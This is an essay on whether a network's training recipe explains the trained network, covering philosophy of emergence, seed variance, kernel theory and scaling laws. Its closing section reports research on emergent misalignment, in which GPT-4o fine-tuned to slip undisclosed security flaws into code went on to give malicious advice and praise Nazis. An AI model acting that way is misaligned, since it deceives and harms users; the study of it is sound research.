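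The savings in computation can be far larger. Streams of gliders can carry signals, so the grid could in principle hold a chess-playing computer of about ten trillion cells. Dennett points out that an observer who recognised the chess computer could predict its next move by asking what a good player would do, though stray cells might break the machine and spoil the prediction. An observer who did not recognise it would have to update trillions of cells through several hundred thousand steps.

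In an earlier essay, quoted at length in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett argues that someone who knows only the rule could be missing something as well as being slow. He uses Robert Nozick's story of Martians whose physics is good enough to predict Wall Street particle by particle. They foresee every movement of a broker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But unless they also see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market, they have missed "something perfectly objective". Despite their perfect predictions, they can't answer what-if questions. Dennett compares them to someone who doesn't realise that many different devices could serve as an engine's spark plug.

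Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, considers cases where there may be no better way to predict what a system will do than to calculate every step. The R pentomino, an arrangement of five cells in the Game of Life, grows into a sprawling mess that throws off gliders. People had to run it to find out whether it grows for ever, and it settles down after 1,103 steps. Bedau calls a large-scale feature weakly emergent if it follows from a system's rules and external conditions, such as its starting state, but only simulation can derive it. He denies that this reflects a human weakness, because even Laplace's ideal calculator, who knows the state of every particle, would have to simulate the system, although she would do it faster.

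These two arguments have different consequences for replay. In Dennett's chess example, the person who updates every cell has overlooked a shorter way to the prediction, whereas in Bedau's cases there is no shorter way. If a network's behaviour followed from its training only by simulation, a replay would be the best derivation anyone could have, and its length would not be a fair objection. But Bedau warns that such derivations can be too detailed for anyone to survey, and that they can hide a simpler explanation that also covers other starting conditions.

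It is also hard to be sure that no shortcut exists. Tabatabaei Ghomi's *Setting the Demons Loose* (2022) gives the example of bacteria that all divide once per generation. Counting them by adding one at a time takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions for n generations, or 1,048,575 for twenty. Doubling the total each generation takes twenty steps, and a good method for calculating powers takes about five. Some processes may have no such shortcut, but Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that this rules out only perfectly precise prediction or a single method that works in every case, and scientists usually want less than that. If supporters of weak emergence insist on perfect precision, almost everything in nature counts as emergent. Under a looser standard, the lack of an exact shortcut no longer guarantees that prediction will fail. So even if replaying the training is the only way to get a network's exact weights, someone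 may still be able to predict roughly what the network will do.

### Knowledge or convenience

A defender of the training recipe can reply that the Martians aren't missing any knowledge. The physics they already know implies that other finger movements would have had the same effect, so they lack only a convenient summary, which limited minds need and they don't. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions a similar empiricist view, on which explanations matter to science only as a means of getting the observations right, and any other value they have is practical or psychological. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports a similar objection from Jessica Wilson, that the concept of weak emergence describes our knowledge and not the world, and Bedau returned to the worry in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*.

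The reply is partly right. Suppose a Martian has calculated what would have happened with other finger movements, a different broker, and every other variation, and has compared the results. It knows which differences matter to the market, and it is hard to see what else there is to know. But it learned this from calculations that it didn't need for predicting the actual order. It also had to decide which outcomes to treat as the same, since the air molecules in the room end up in different places every time. A replay of training calculates only what actually happened, so someone who has done nothing else is like a Martian who has watched a single order.

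The reply also changes who is supposed to do the understanding. Barnett asked about a person who has studied an algorithm for a few hours, and the philosopher Paul Humphreys also has people in mind. As Duede explains Humphreys's idea, a process is epistemically opaque if a scientist can't possibly know everything about it that bears on whether to accept its results. This definition can't show that an unlimited mind would miss anything, but we don't have unlimited minds to inspect our networks. If all eight billion of us would need 15,000 years to work out what follows from a specification, we don't know what follows from it, even though we have the specification.

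### How a thing came about and how it works

In 1961, the biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had begun its migration on a particular night in August. The proximate cause, in Mayr's terms, was that the shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate and a cold front then set it off. The ultimate cause was that warblers eat insects and would starve if they stayed for the winter, so evolution favoured those that left. Training is roughly like the evolutionary history, since it explains why the network has its weights. How those weights turn a photograph into the word "bicycle" is a question about proximate causes.

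Knowing the ultimate cause usually leaves the proximate one open. We can't tell from the danger of starvation whether a warbler responds to day length or temperature. The reverse is also true. The one-weight network ends up tripling its input whether w starts at 1 or at 5, so we can't recover the starting value from how it works.

Dennett's pictures also show that knowing how something was made doesn't settle what it contains. He made some of them by printing exact bars and scattering noise over them. He made others by starting with loose clusters of black dots and repeatedly changing three dots in a column to whichever colour most of them had, until edges appeared. The two methods produce similar bars, and someone who only wants to describe a picture can ignore which one was used. He made another picture with the bar-printing program but added so much noise that no trace of the bars remained.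 He knew the program had printed bars, but he didn't think it made sense to say that the picture still contained them. In the same way, knowing that a training collection contained certain facts doesn't settle whether the network learned them.

But a replay is far more complete than an evolutionary explanation. Mayr cites a pressure that acted on warblers, whereas a training specification determines every weight. The equivalent for a warbler would be a film of every molecule in all its ancestors, ending with the bird itself. That film would contain the mechanism, but we would still have to examine the bird to find out how it navigates, and the earlier footage might not help.

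A training history can sometimes help explain a network. Gensyn's developers explained a failure by tracing how the spacing between rounding levels had drifted during training. In the one-weight network, the aim of training explains the result almost completely, because w = 3 is the only value that brings the loss to zero. A history explains the most when the outcome depends little on the steps training took, and in that case a person hardly needs to replay them.

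### Transparent training, opaque networks

Barnett's complaint that the commenter had shown only the training procedure to be transparent is close to an argument in academic philosophy. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey (2024) use the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between two kinds of transparency. A system is algorithmically transparent if people know the rules that govern it, and structurally transparent if they can see how its code carries out those rules. Duede and Davey hold that training is transparent in both ways, since students often write the code in a first course. They hold that the trained network is transparent in neither way, because nobody can say what rules take it from input to output.

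Duede and Davey compare two ways of proving that four colours are enough for any map. In 1977, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them, which took over a month. No one could read through the result, but at any moment Appel and Haken could in principle have said which case the computer was working on and what it was doing, because it followed the method they would have used themselves. In the hypothetical alternative, mathematicians train a network to recognise whether a case is four-colourable, and it has never made a mistake. After a minute it reports that all 1,834 cases are four-colourable. Since nobody knows what method it used, Duede and Davey conclude that the mathematicians have a good track record but no mathematical knowledge. They could get that knowledge if the network also wrote out a proof and an ordinary, transparent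 program checked it.

People know the network's method in the sense that anyone can follow its arithmetic, but Duede and Davey call this transparency trivial, for a reason Duede had already given. People can inspect every weight, but they generally can't interpret the resulting formula in terms of the network's subject matter. In the computer proof, a step might mean "this region can't be red", but a multiplication inside a network usually has no such meaning.

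Creel also describes a third kind of transparency, which concerns what happened in a particular run on a particular machine. Exact replay provides this unusually well. The ByteDance engineers who traced a divergence to the first wrong bit had more of it than most users of ordinary software get. But exact replay adds to what people know about the training, which Duede and Davey already considered transparent, and leaves the trained network's rules as obscure as before.

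Other philosophers doubt that training is so transparent. Florian Boge distinguishes how a network changes in response to data from what it has learned, and considers both opaque. Anders Søgaard calls a network training-opaque if experts cannot say, on inspection, how the data brought about its weights. Stein and Raidl (2026) discuss both accounts in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. Whether a replay removes Søgaard's kind of opacity depends on what "on inspection" allows. With a complete record of OPEN-1B's training, an expert could look up how much each batch of text had moved a given weight. The record for that one weight would have 80,957 entries, and nearly every entry would depend on the values of many other weights at the time.

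### Whether full access removes learning opacity

If Stein and Raidl are right, Barnett conceded too much when he accepted that training was transparent. They distinguish prediction opacity, which is not knowing what patterns a finished network has encoded, from learning opacity, which is not understanding how the weights change during training and what effects those changes have. They accept that someone with the code, data and settings has a complete and accurate representation of training, but argue that this person may still not understand how the network learns, because training resembles the complex systems that scientists study in nature. In their comparison, the weights correspond to the animals in an ecosystem, the update rule to the laws that govern the animals, and the training data to the environment. They argue that both systems involve feedback and are sensitive to their starting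 conditions and environment.

Sensitivity to starting conditions means that small differences at the beginning can become large. For example, Stein and Raidl take a number x and repeatedly replace it with 4x(1 − x). After ten rounds, 0.51 becomes 0.530, while 0.52 becomes 0.996. This causes trouble in the natural sciences because nobody can measure a starting state exactly. Stein and Raidl acknowledge that researchers who train networks don't have this problem, but argue that sensitivity limits what the philosopher Johannes Lenhard calls pragmatic understanding. This is the ability to control an outcome and to foresee its general character without exact calculation.

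Their own example, a rule that replaces x with 4x(1 − x) each round, shows that sensitivity to the starting value doesn't always prevent understanding. If x = sin²θ, then 4x(1 − x) = sin²(2θ), so each round doubles the angle θ. Anyone who knows the exact starting value can multiply its θ by 1,024 and calculate the tenth round's value directly.

Stein and Raidl's evidence about networks is weaker than the comparison suggests. Glorot and Bengio found in 2010 that changing the range from which they drew the starting weights could change the test error by about 12 percentage points. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues found that the width of the bell curve from which they drew the weights could determine whether a network learned at all. Both teams compared different initialisations, not different seeds, so their results don't show that two seeds under the same initialisation lead to importantly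 different networks. Stein and Raidl acknowledge that the choice of distribution matters more than the precise starting values, but they consider a change in one of its settings small. Such a change rescales all the weights at once, so it is more like replacing the 4 in the formula than moving from 0.51 to 0.52.

It also doesn't show that the effect was unpredictable. Kaiming He and colleagues had calculated that signals would fade from layer to layer under the older rule, and they chose a wider curve to prevent this. Stein and Raidl's observation that engineers still have few such principles and often guess is better supported.

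The argument from feedback starts from the fact that every weight's next step depends on the gradient, which depends on all the current weights. Predators and prey affect each other in a similar way, and scientists often simulate what each animal will do because they can't find a formula for it. Machine-learning researchers can run the training itself, but they then have to generalise from experiments. Stein and Raidl list what goes wrong: researchers design experiments that favour the results they want, concentrate on performance, leave important concepts vague, and use statistical tests whose assumptions rarely hold. These problems are good reasons to distrust some published findings, but better research habits could fix several of them.

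Feedback alone also can't rule out a formula. The one-weight network has the same loop, since w determines the gradient and the gradient changes w, but if w starts at 1 and the step size is 0.1, w after n steps is exactly 3 − 2 × 0.2ⁿ. Stein and Raidl suggest only that feedback might be a source of the difficulty. The number of weights and the nonlinear functions between the layers probably matter too.

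Stein and Raidl make their best case with the training data. In one experiment, a network learned to classify shapes, and how well it later performed depended on whether it was trained on regular shapes such as squares and circles before more varied ones, and on when the switch happened. In another, Koh and Liang altered a single training picture too slightly for people to notice, and the trained network changed its answers for 16 of 30 test pictures. This is evidence against the idea that people can tell what a network will learn by looking at its data, even though they can read the data more easily than the weights. However, Koh and Liang found the alteration by calculating what it would do, so its effect could be predicted mathematically, though not by looking at the picture. Stein and Raidl leave open whether sensitivity to data also prevents general explanations of learning, because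 they know of no study that has tested whether such an explanation still holds when the data change.

Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity comes from the structure of machine learning rather than from human cognitive limits, and that some of it may be irreducible. That is hard to reconcile with their reliance on pragmatic understanding. What people can foresee without exact calculation depends on their skills and theories, so it can improve. Having the specification doesn't give anyone this ability, as the one-weight network showed, but someone may still acquire it. Stein and Raidl suggest looking for a coarser description of training. Ecologists can write equations for predator and prey populations even when they can't write them for each animal, and something similar might work for quantities that summarise millions of weights.

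## How much can be predicted before a network is trained

Stein and Raidl's rule, which replaces x with 4x(1 − x) each round, is sensitive to its starting value x₀, but any later value can be calculated without working through the rounds before it. Each round doubles an angle, so the value after n rounds is xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x₀). Any error in the angle doubles too, so the result is still sensitive to x₀. Starting values of 0.51 and 0.52 give angles 0.01 radians apart, and by round ten the gap is about 10 radians, more than a full circle. But a training specification fixes the starting weights exactly, so if training had a formula like this one, someone with the specification could use it to predict the trained network.

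Someone who doesn't know the starting value can still use the same rule to make a rougher forecast. From almost any start, about a fifth of the values in a long run fall below 0.1, and they can rely on this even if they can't predict the next value. So someone who wants to predict how a network will turn out before training it could hope for a formula that skips the training steps, or for patterns that hold for any seed.

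### What one changed weight does

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measure how sensitive training is to small changes in a network's weights, using a procedure they call spawn-and-perturb. They train a network up to a chosen step, copy it, and slightly change the copy's weights. Then they train both networks to the end on the same examples in the same order, with all other randomness held fixed, so any difference between the finished networks must come from that change.

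Researchers can judge whether two trained networks are really different by measuring the loss barrier between them. They mix the two sets of weights, θ and θ′, in every proportion α between 0 and 1, and compare the loss L of each mixture with the same weighted average of the two networks' losses. The barrier is the largest excess, max over α of L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′). If it is close to zero, the two networks lie in the same valley of the loss. A high barrier between two good networks means that some mixture of their weights performs much worse than either network.

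A network with two weights, f(x) = abx, fits the earlier training example (input 2, desired output 6) perfectly with either a = 1, b = 3 or a = 3, b = 1. Halfway between these settings, a = b = 2, so the output is 8 and the squared error is 4. The barrier is therefore 4, although both networks triple their input. A barrier doesn't prove that two networks behave differently, so Kwok and colleagues had to check for that separately.

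Their main experiments used a small image classifier and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a large barrier at the end. The same changes produced much lower barriers when made after only 0.5 per cent of the training. Halfway through, only changes a tenth as large as the original random weights produced any barrier.

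The evidence suggests that the two networks learned different things, rather than the same thing with their units in a different order. Kwok and colleagues rearranged the units of one network to match the other as closely as they could, but this did not lower the barriers. The activity in the networks' last layers also differed more when the barriers were higher. Kwok and colleagues concede that a better matching method might lower the barriers.

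But training isn't chaotic in the way the rule 4x(1 − x) is. Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the two sets of weights nor the barrier grew exponentially, and the curves for large and small initial changes almost coincided. They don't know what mechanism produces this pattern. Using wider and shallower networks and increasing the step size more gradually at the beginning made training steadier, but a change at the very start still produced a barrier.

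In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained two image classifiers that initially differed only in one first-layer weight, by the smallest amount the number format can represent (for example, −0.0066514308 versus −0.0066514313). After three passes through the training data, one network classified 41 per cent of the test pictures correctly and the other 31 per cent. By the end of training, their accuracies were nearly the same, at 90.12 and 90.0 per cent.

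Summers and Dinneen expressed the sensitivity as a condition number, which is the change in the result divided by the change in the starting weight. They reported 1.8 × 10⁷ for the loss and 2.6 × 10⁸ for the accuracy (in percentage points). In the same experiments, altering one bit produced about as much variation as drawing entirely new starting weights. If the result varies by the same amount however small the change, dividing by a smaller change gives a larger condition number, so the number mostly reflects how finely the computer can alter a weight.

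New starting weights, a new order of examples, new random cropping of the pictures, and GPU software that rounds differently from run to run each made two networks disagree on 10.5 to 10.7 per cent of the test pictures. So the rounding differences that developers must control for an exact replay can change a network's answers as much as a new seed can. Single-layer models don't have this problem. Summers and Dinneen found that after a one-bit change, a linear model's weights stayed close to the original's throughout training.

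The two teams seem to disagree about timing, but they ran different experiments and measured different things. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data before introducing random variation, and the finished networks still varied almost as much as if it had been there from the start. Kwok and colleagues found that training had become much steadier long before that point, but they made one change and then removed all randomness, whereas Summers and Dinneen kept it until the end. The measurements matter too, because two networks can be in the same valley, with no barrier between them, and still give different answers to some pictures.

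### Sixty thousand runs of the same recipe

It may still be possible to predict some things about a network before training it. Summers and Dinneen's two networks reached almost the same accuracy by very different routes. For *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained the same kind of network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. On average, the networks classified 94.42 per cent of the 10,000 test pictures correctly. The best run was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the worst, a difference that researchers would ordinarily consider a worthwhile improvement.

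Jordan asked whether the lucky seeds had produced better networks. He divided the test pictures into two halves and picked the quarter of the runs that did best on one half. On the other half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 percentage points, so their advantage was mostly limited to the pictures he had used to choose them. He estimated that on an unlimited test set, the accuracy of different runs would have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of about 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.15 on the actual test set.

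The reason is that each network's mistakes on different pictures were almost independent of each other. For example, 36.2 per cent of the networks classified one picture correctly and 60.7 per cent classified another correctly. If success on one were unrelated to success on the other, 21.97 per cent should have got both right, and 21.83 per cent did. Each run is like tossing a separate weighted coin for every picture, and over thousands of pictures the tosses average out.

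Jordan also derived a formula for the size of the variation on tasks with two classes. The variance in test accuracy is about e/2n, where e is the average error rate and n is the number of test pictures. With an error rate of 5 per cent and 10,000 pictures, this gives a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. The formula closely matched his measurements on 511 two-class tasks. It relies on a property called calibration, which means that if, for example, about a third of the trained networks call each picture in a group a cat, then about a third of those pictures are cats.

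This variation is harmless if someone only needs a classifier with a certain accuracy, because they can train one network and ignore the seed. But to learn how the network will classify one difficult picture, they would have to run the recipe. In advance, they could say at most that about 36 per cent of seeds lead to the right answer, and they would know this only because somebody had already trained thousands of networks.

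Jordan also found cases where the seed affected overall quality. He trained 1,000 networks on photographs, and their underlying accuracy varied about seven times as much on sketches as on photographs. When he trained the language model BERT-large further on a small task, its underlying accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, ten times that of the smaller BERT-base. A recipe that gives consistent results on familiar material may not do so on unfamiliar material, where people often most want a forecast.

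### Language models from ten seeds

Researchers have repeated the training of smaller language models, though nobody trains a large one 60,000 times. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run's random seed set both the starting weights and the order of the text. At a given size, the models reached similar accuracy and improved at similar points in training. Models of every size began to give sensible answers after about 1,000 of their 143,000 training steps. Only two of the fifty runs stood out. Both were at the largest size, and their loss had jumped during training.

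The seed makes little difference to how many questions a model gets right, but a considerable difference to which ones. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of models trained with different seeds using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two models always choose the same answer and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5, which on questions with four equally popular options would mean the same choice about 62 times in 100.

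Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five seeds per size from the same collection and compared the models' next-word probabilities to see when they diverge. In the first 16 steps, every model treats all words as about equally likely. Until about step 256, the models become more alike because they all learn how common each word is. They then diverge until about step 2,000, as each begins to use the surrounding text in its own way. After that, the larger models slowly become more similar again, but the smallest hardly do.

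All of the models get better at predicting text during the phase when they grow apart. They improve in different ways, so progress doesn't make them interchangeable. Fehlauer and colleagues also found that the models end up agreeing about common words and grammatical words such as "the", but disagree more about rare words at the end of training than at the start.

Some abilities are even harder to forecast, because a model either acquires them or doesn't. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many network sizes, networks trained with different random seeds split into one group that could do it and another that mostly failed. Even when the chance of acquiring an ability rises gradually with size, the ability can seem to appear suddenly at a certain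 size if researchers train only one network of each size, as they usually do.

Zhao and colleagues found something similar in real language models. They reset the last attention layer and output layer of finished models to random values, then trained the models further, with 80 random seeds. When a tenth of the extra training data consisted of multiple-choice questions, the versions of the model with half a billion weights split into two groups. One group never learned to answer in the required format and scored close to zero, while the other scored at least as well as guessing. All 80 versions of a model three times as large learned the format.

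Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the same effect in ordinary training, using the collection with ten runs per size. They tested whether each model could continue a sequence that had occurred earlier in the text. In some runs, the smaller models never learned to do this. All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned it, but at different points in training. A person with the specification could therefore give the odds that a small model would learn to copy, and could be confident that a larger one would, but would not know when.

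This suggests that larger models are more predictable, but most of the evidence comes from models that are tiny by current standards. Few researchers can afford to train a large model with several seeds. *PolyPythias* mentions an earlier team that trained ten models with 7 billion weights but didn't release the intermediate versions. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether training a language model on artificial data before real text helps it. With three seeds at 3 billion weights, the same broad categories of tasks benefited each time. But the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run might have suggested either that the artificial data harmed the model's grammar or that it helped.

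Research on the later stages of training has hardly begun to account for differences between repeated runs. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) cites several recent papers on how reinforcement learning changes the insides of language models, but its authors know of none that compares those changes with the differences between repeated runs. Without that comparison, readers can't tell which changes reinforcement learning produces every time and which depend on the random seed.

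### A formula for very wide networks

For one kind of network, mathematicians have found a counterpart to the formula for 4x(1 − x). Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied what happens as the layers become infinitely wide. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, then showed how to write down the trained function. If the loss is the squared error and training takes small steps until it has removed all the error on the examples, the finished network is

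f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)).

Here X stands for the training inputs and y for the desired outputs. The function f₀ is the network with its random starting weights, so y − f₀(X) lists its errors before training. K is the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f₀(x) · ∇f₀(x′). To compute it for two inputs x and x′, we find the slope of the output with respect to each weight at both inputs, multiply the two slopes for each weight, and add up the products. The kernel measures how much the output for x moves when training corrects the output for x′. K(X, X) is the table of these values for every pair of training inputs, and K(x, X) lists the values for a new input x paired with each training input.

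The formula comes from replacing the network with a straight-line approximation. If the weights move only a little from their starting values θ₀, the output changes roughly in proportion to that movement, so f(x; θ) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · (θ − θ₀). The slopes ∇f₀(x) then stay fixed during training, so K does too, and the errors on the training examples shrink towards zero at rates that K determines. The inverse table K(X, X)⁻¹ determines how much each example must contribute in total for all the training outputs to be correct at once, and K(x, X) transfers those contributions to the new input.

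The one-weight network f(x) = wx is a simple example because its output is exactly proportional to its weight. Its slope with respect to w is x, so K(x, x′) = xx′. Suppose w starts at 1 and the only training example has input 2 and target 6. Then f₀(x) = x, the initial error is 6 − 2 = 4, K(x, 2) = 2x and K(2, 2) = 4. Without running any gradient descent, the formula gives the trained network, x + (2x/4) × 4 = 3x.

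The output of most networks isn't proportional to their weights. Suppose the two-weight network f(x) = abx starts with a = b = 1, and training has to raise its output for input 2 from 2 to 6. The output has a slope of 2 with respect to each weight, so according to the straight-line approximation, raising both by 1 should be enough. But a = b = 2 gives an output of 8, because the slope for each weight grows as the other weight grows. Training with small steps stops when both reach √3, about 1.73. In a very wide network, thousands of weights contribute to the change in output, so each needs to move only slightly and the slopes hardly change. Lee and colleagues measured this in networks of increasing width and found that the relative movement of the weights shrank as the theory predicted.

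At infinite width, the kernel also no longer depends on the seed, so the seed affects the trained network only through f₀. Lee and colleagues could therefore calculate the average prediction over all seeds and how much individual networks would vary around it. Their calculations agreed well with groups of networks they trained, including some of practical size. This provides much more information than a replay, which produces a single network and doesn't show how another seed would have turned out.

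The formula also helps someone understand training without a detailed calculation. Jacot and colleagues showed that training most quickly corrects the patterns of error to which the kernel gives the most weight. This suggests why stopping training early can help, since the network may have learned the main patterns before it starts fitting chance features of the data.

The formula doesn't always save work, though. K(X, X) has an entry for every pair of training examples, so using the formula on the 60,000 digits of MNIST means inverting a table of 3.6 billion numbers. For OPEN-1B, with 400 billion tokens, the table would have about 1.6 × 10²³ entries, and just filling it in would take more operations than the roughly 3.9 × 10²¹ needed to train the model.

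### Why ordinary networks depart from it

A more serious objection is that the formula describes networks that don't learn features, which is what makes deep learning useful. In successful networks, the hidden layers learn features, meaning they come to represent inputs in new ways that suit the task. This requires a hidden unit's response to a given input to change during training. At the infinite width that Lee and colleagues studied, the response doesn't change noticeably, and the network fits the data by recombining the responses that its random starting weights produced.

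*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) uses a small experiment to show the difference between what theorists call lazy and rich training. A network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. If the larger network's output is multiplied by 30, training is lazy, and the weights barely move although the loss falls. If the output is multiplied by 0.1, training is rich, and the weights grow a great deal and gather around the three directions that the smaller network uses. The data and the layout of the network are the same in both cases.

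Predictions based on lazy training tend to overestimate how many examples a real network needs, because a network that learns features can exploit structure in the data. A different way of taking the width to infinity, which makes the starting output smaller, keeps feature learning. The resulting networks are harder to analyse, and no comparable general formula gives their trained function. Engineers have still used this theory successfully to adjust settings as a network gets wider, so they can find a good step size on a small model and use it for a large one.

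Lazy training is also relevant in practice. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models stay close to the straight-line approximation during fine-tuning, the short further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Someone who knows the data and the starting weights may therefore be able to predict a good part of the result of fine-tuning, but those weights come from a long training run that the formula doesn't cover.

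### The average path of gradient descent

In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) tried to explain why gradient descent works at all with the step sizes engineers use. They studied ordinary networks and did not try to predict every step.

The one-weight network, whose loss has slope 8w − 24, overshoots the minimum by more at each step if the step size η is above 0.25. The 8 is the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast its slope changes. In general, gradient descent overshoots more and more in any direction where the curvature exceeds 2/η. Experiments showed that training can succeed even when the curvature passes this limit, contrary to what textbook theory assumed. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, with a step size of 0.01, the highest curvature climbs until it passes the limit of 200 at around step 2,900. The weights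 begin to swing from side to side and the loss goes up. Then the curvature drops by itself, the swings die down, and the cycle starts again.

The swings themselves cause the drop. If the weights are a distance x to one side of a valley's floor, the loss is higher than on the floor by about ½Sx², where S is the curvature across the valley. A part of the valley with a smaller S reduces that excess, so gradient descent drifts towards it while it swings. The one-weight network can't escape in this way because its curvature is 8 everywhere. For a single swinging direction, Cohen and colleagues describe the average path by

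dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)],

where w now stands for all the weights, t counts steps, and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. They don't need to measure σ², because it must have exactly the value that keeps S at 2/η. They call this smooth path a central flow. On several practical kinds of network, it closely predicted the smoothed loss over long stretches of training.

A central flow doesn't remove the need for training, since following it still requires computing gradients and curvatures all along the path. It is useful because someone who understands the argument can say before a run that doubling the step size will halve the curvature at which training settles, and that a rise in the loss need not mean anything has gone wrong. De Regt and Dieks ask for this kind of anticipation without exact calculation.

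The theory so far covers training that uses all the examples at every step, but engineers nearly always use small batches. Cohen and colleagues also take as given that the curvature tends to rise, and nobody has yet explained why it does in realistic networks.

### Forecasts from smaller models

The forecasts that companies rely on most do not require a theory of how the weights change during training. Within a family of similar networks, the final loss on new text follows a power law as developers increase the computing power, the amount of data or the number of weights. These relationships are called scaling laws. For computing power C, the loss is roughly aC⁻ᵇ, so every tenfold increase in C reduces it by the same proportion, which is about 11 per cent if b = 0.05. The relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so developers can train several small models, extend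 the line, and estimate the loss of a large model before they pay to train it.

Scaling laws can successfully predict a network's loss before it is trained, but the predictions depend on earlier training runs. Simon and colleagues report that researchers still don't know why the loss follows a power law. Some explanations involve the structure of the data, while others also involve the architecture or the training method. No existing theory can reliably calculate the exponent b for a realistic network from its specification. Forecasters can therefore predict the loss without being able to fully explain it, although they can use a scaling law to answer one what-if question, namely what would happen if the model were bigger.

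The loss is also an average over many words, so a precise forecast of it can leave the model's abilities uncertain. Zhao and colleagues' networks are an example. If half the seeds at some size learn to add long numbers and half don't, the average score isn't close to the score of any one network. Zhao and colleagues argue that forecasters should estimate both the probability that a run acquires an ability and how well it performs if it does.

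### How far a theory of training has come

In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, Roberts and Yaida (2021) wrote that people know how a network computes its output, since they can list every operation, but not why it computes one particular function rather than another. This distinction fits the argument about replay well. Roberts and Yaida hoped to explain networks the way physicists explained the pressure and temperature of steam, without following each molecule.

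Five years later, Simon and colleagues have made the most ambitious case that such a theory is on its way. They agree with the defender of the training recipe that "nothing about the learning process is hidden." They see the obstacle as complexity, because millions of weights affect one another and nobody has a simple description of the data. They are encouraged that some special cases can be solved, that infinitely wide networks resemble real ones in some respects, and that networks with different architectures often learn similar things. They want to build something close to the coarse description of training that Stein and Raidl wished for as a remedy for learning opacity.

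They advocate this research programme, and the title of their paper is a prediction. But they acknowledge that theory plays little part in everyday practice, that engineers found most of their methods by trial and error, and that each solvable model captures only part of what real networks do. They consider it nearly hopeless to follow individual weights in a practical network. They also expect the theory to be too low-level to explain what a network's computations mean, and they look to researchers who study the insides of trained networks for that explanation.

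If the results from other language models carry over, someone given OPEN-1B's complete specification before training began could have estimated its final loss from a few smaller runs. They could also have predicted that it would learn how common words are before it learned to use context, and that seed 43 would lead to much the same average scores as seed 42. They could not have predicted which test questions it would get right, how it would treat rare words, or whether this run would acquire a given ability at the edge of what a model of that size can learn. They also could not have worked out its 1.61 billion weights without doing the training.

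None of the forecasts in the first group uses the seed, the exact order of the documents or the rule for rounding a × b + c. An exact replay depends on those details, but outside special cases such as very wide networks, nobody knows how to predict anything from them without running the training.

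## Behaviour that surprised people who knew the training

A company can forecast its model's loss without knowing how the model will behave toward users. Since 2025, researchers have fine-tuned language models on small datasets they wrote or generated themselves, and several times the models have behaved in ways the researchers hadn't expected.

### Insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the best-known case by accident in 2025 and published it in *Nature* the following year. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's stronger models, on conversations in which a seemingly inexperienced user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with an unrequested security flaw, without mentioning it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious advice and praised Nazis in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. When the researchers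 asked which historical figures it would invite to a dinner party, it listed leading Nazis. They named this effect emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had produced many other kinds.

Owain Evans, a member of the team, said in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, that he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect. The team had also asked some people to guess the outcome without telling them it was surprising, and these people didn't expect it. Evans called this "a little survey", so it is weak evidence about how many experts would have guessed wrong.

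To find out what in the data was responsible, the team trained models on altered versions of it. When they removed the flaws from the code, the misalignment disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when the code kept its flaws but the user had asked for them, for example to use in a computer security class. The misalignment seemed to depend on the assistant harming someone without their knowledge. These results answer useful what-if questions, but the team got each answer by training another model.

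According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and much smaller in weaker models. Evans suspects that weaker models don't recognise what is wrong with giving someone flawed code without telling them, though he says nobody fully understands the differences between models.

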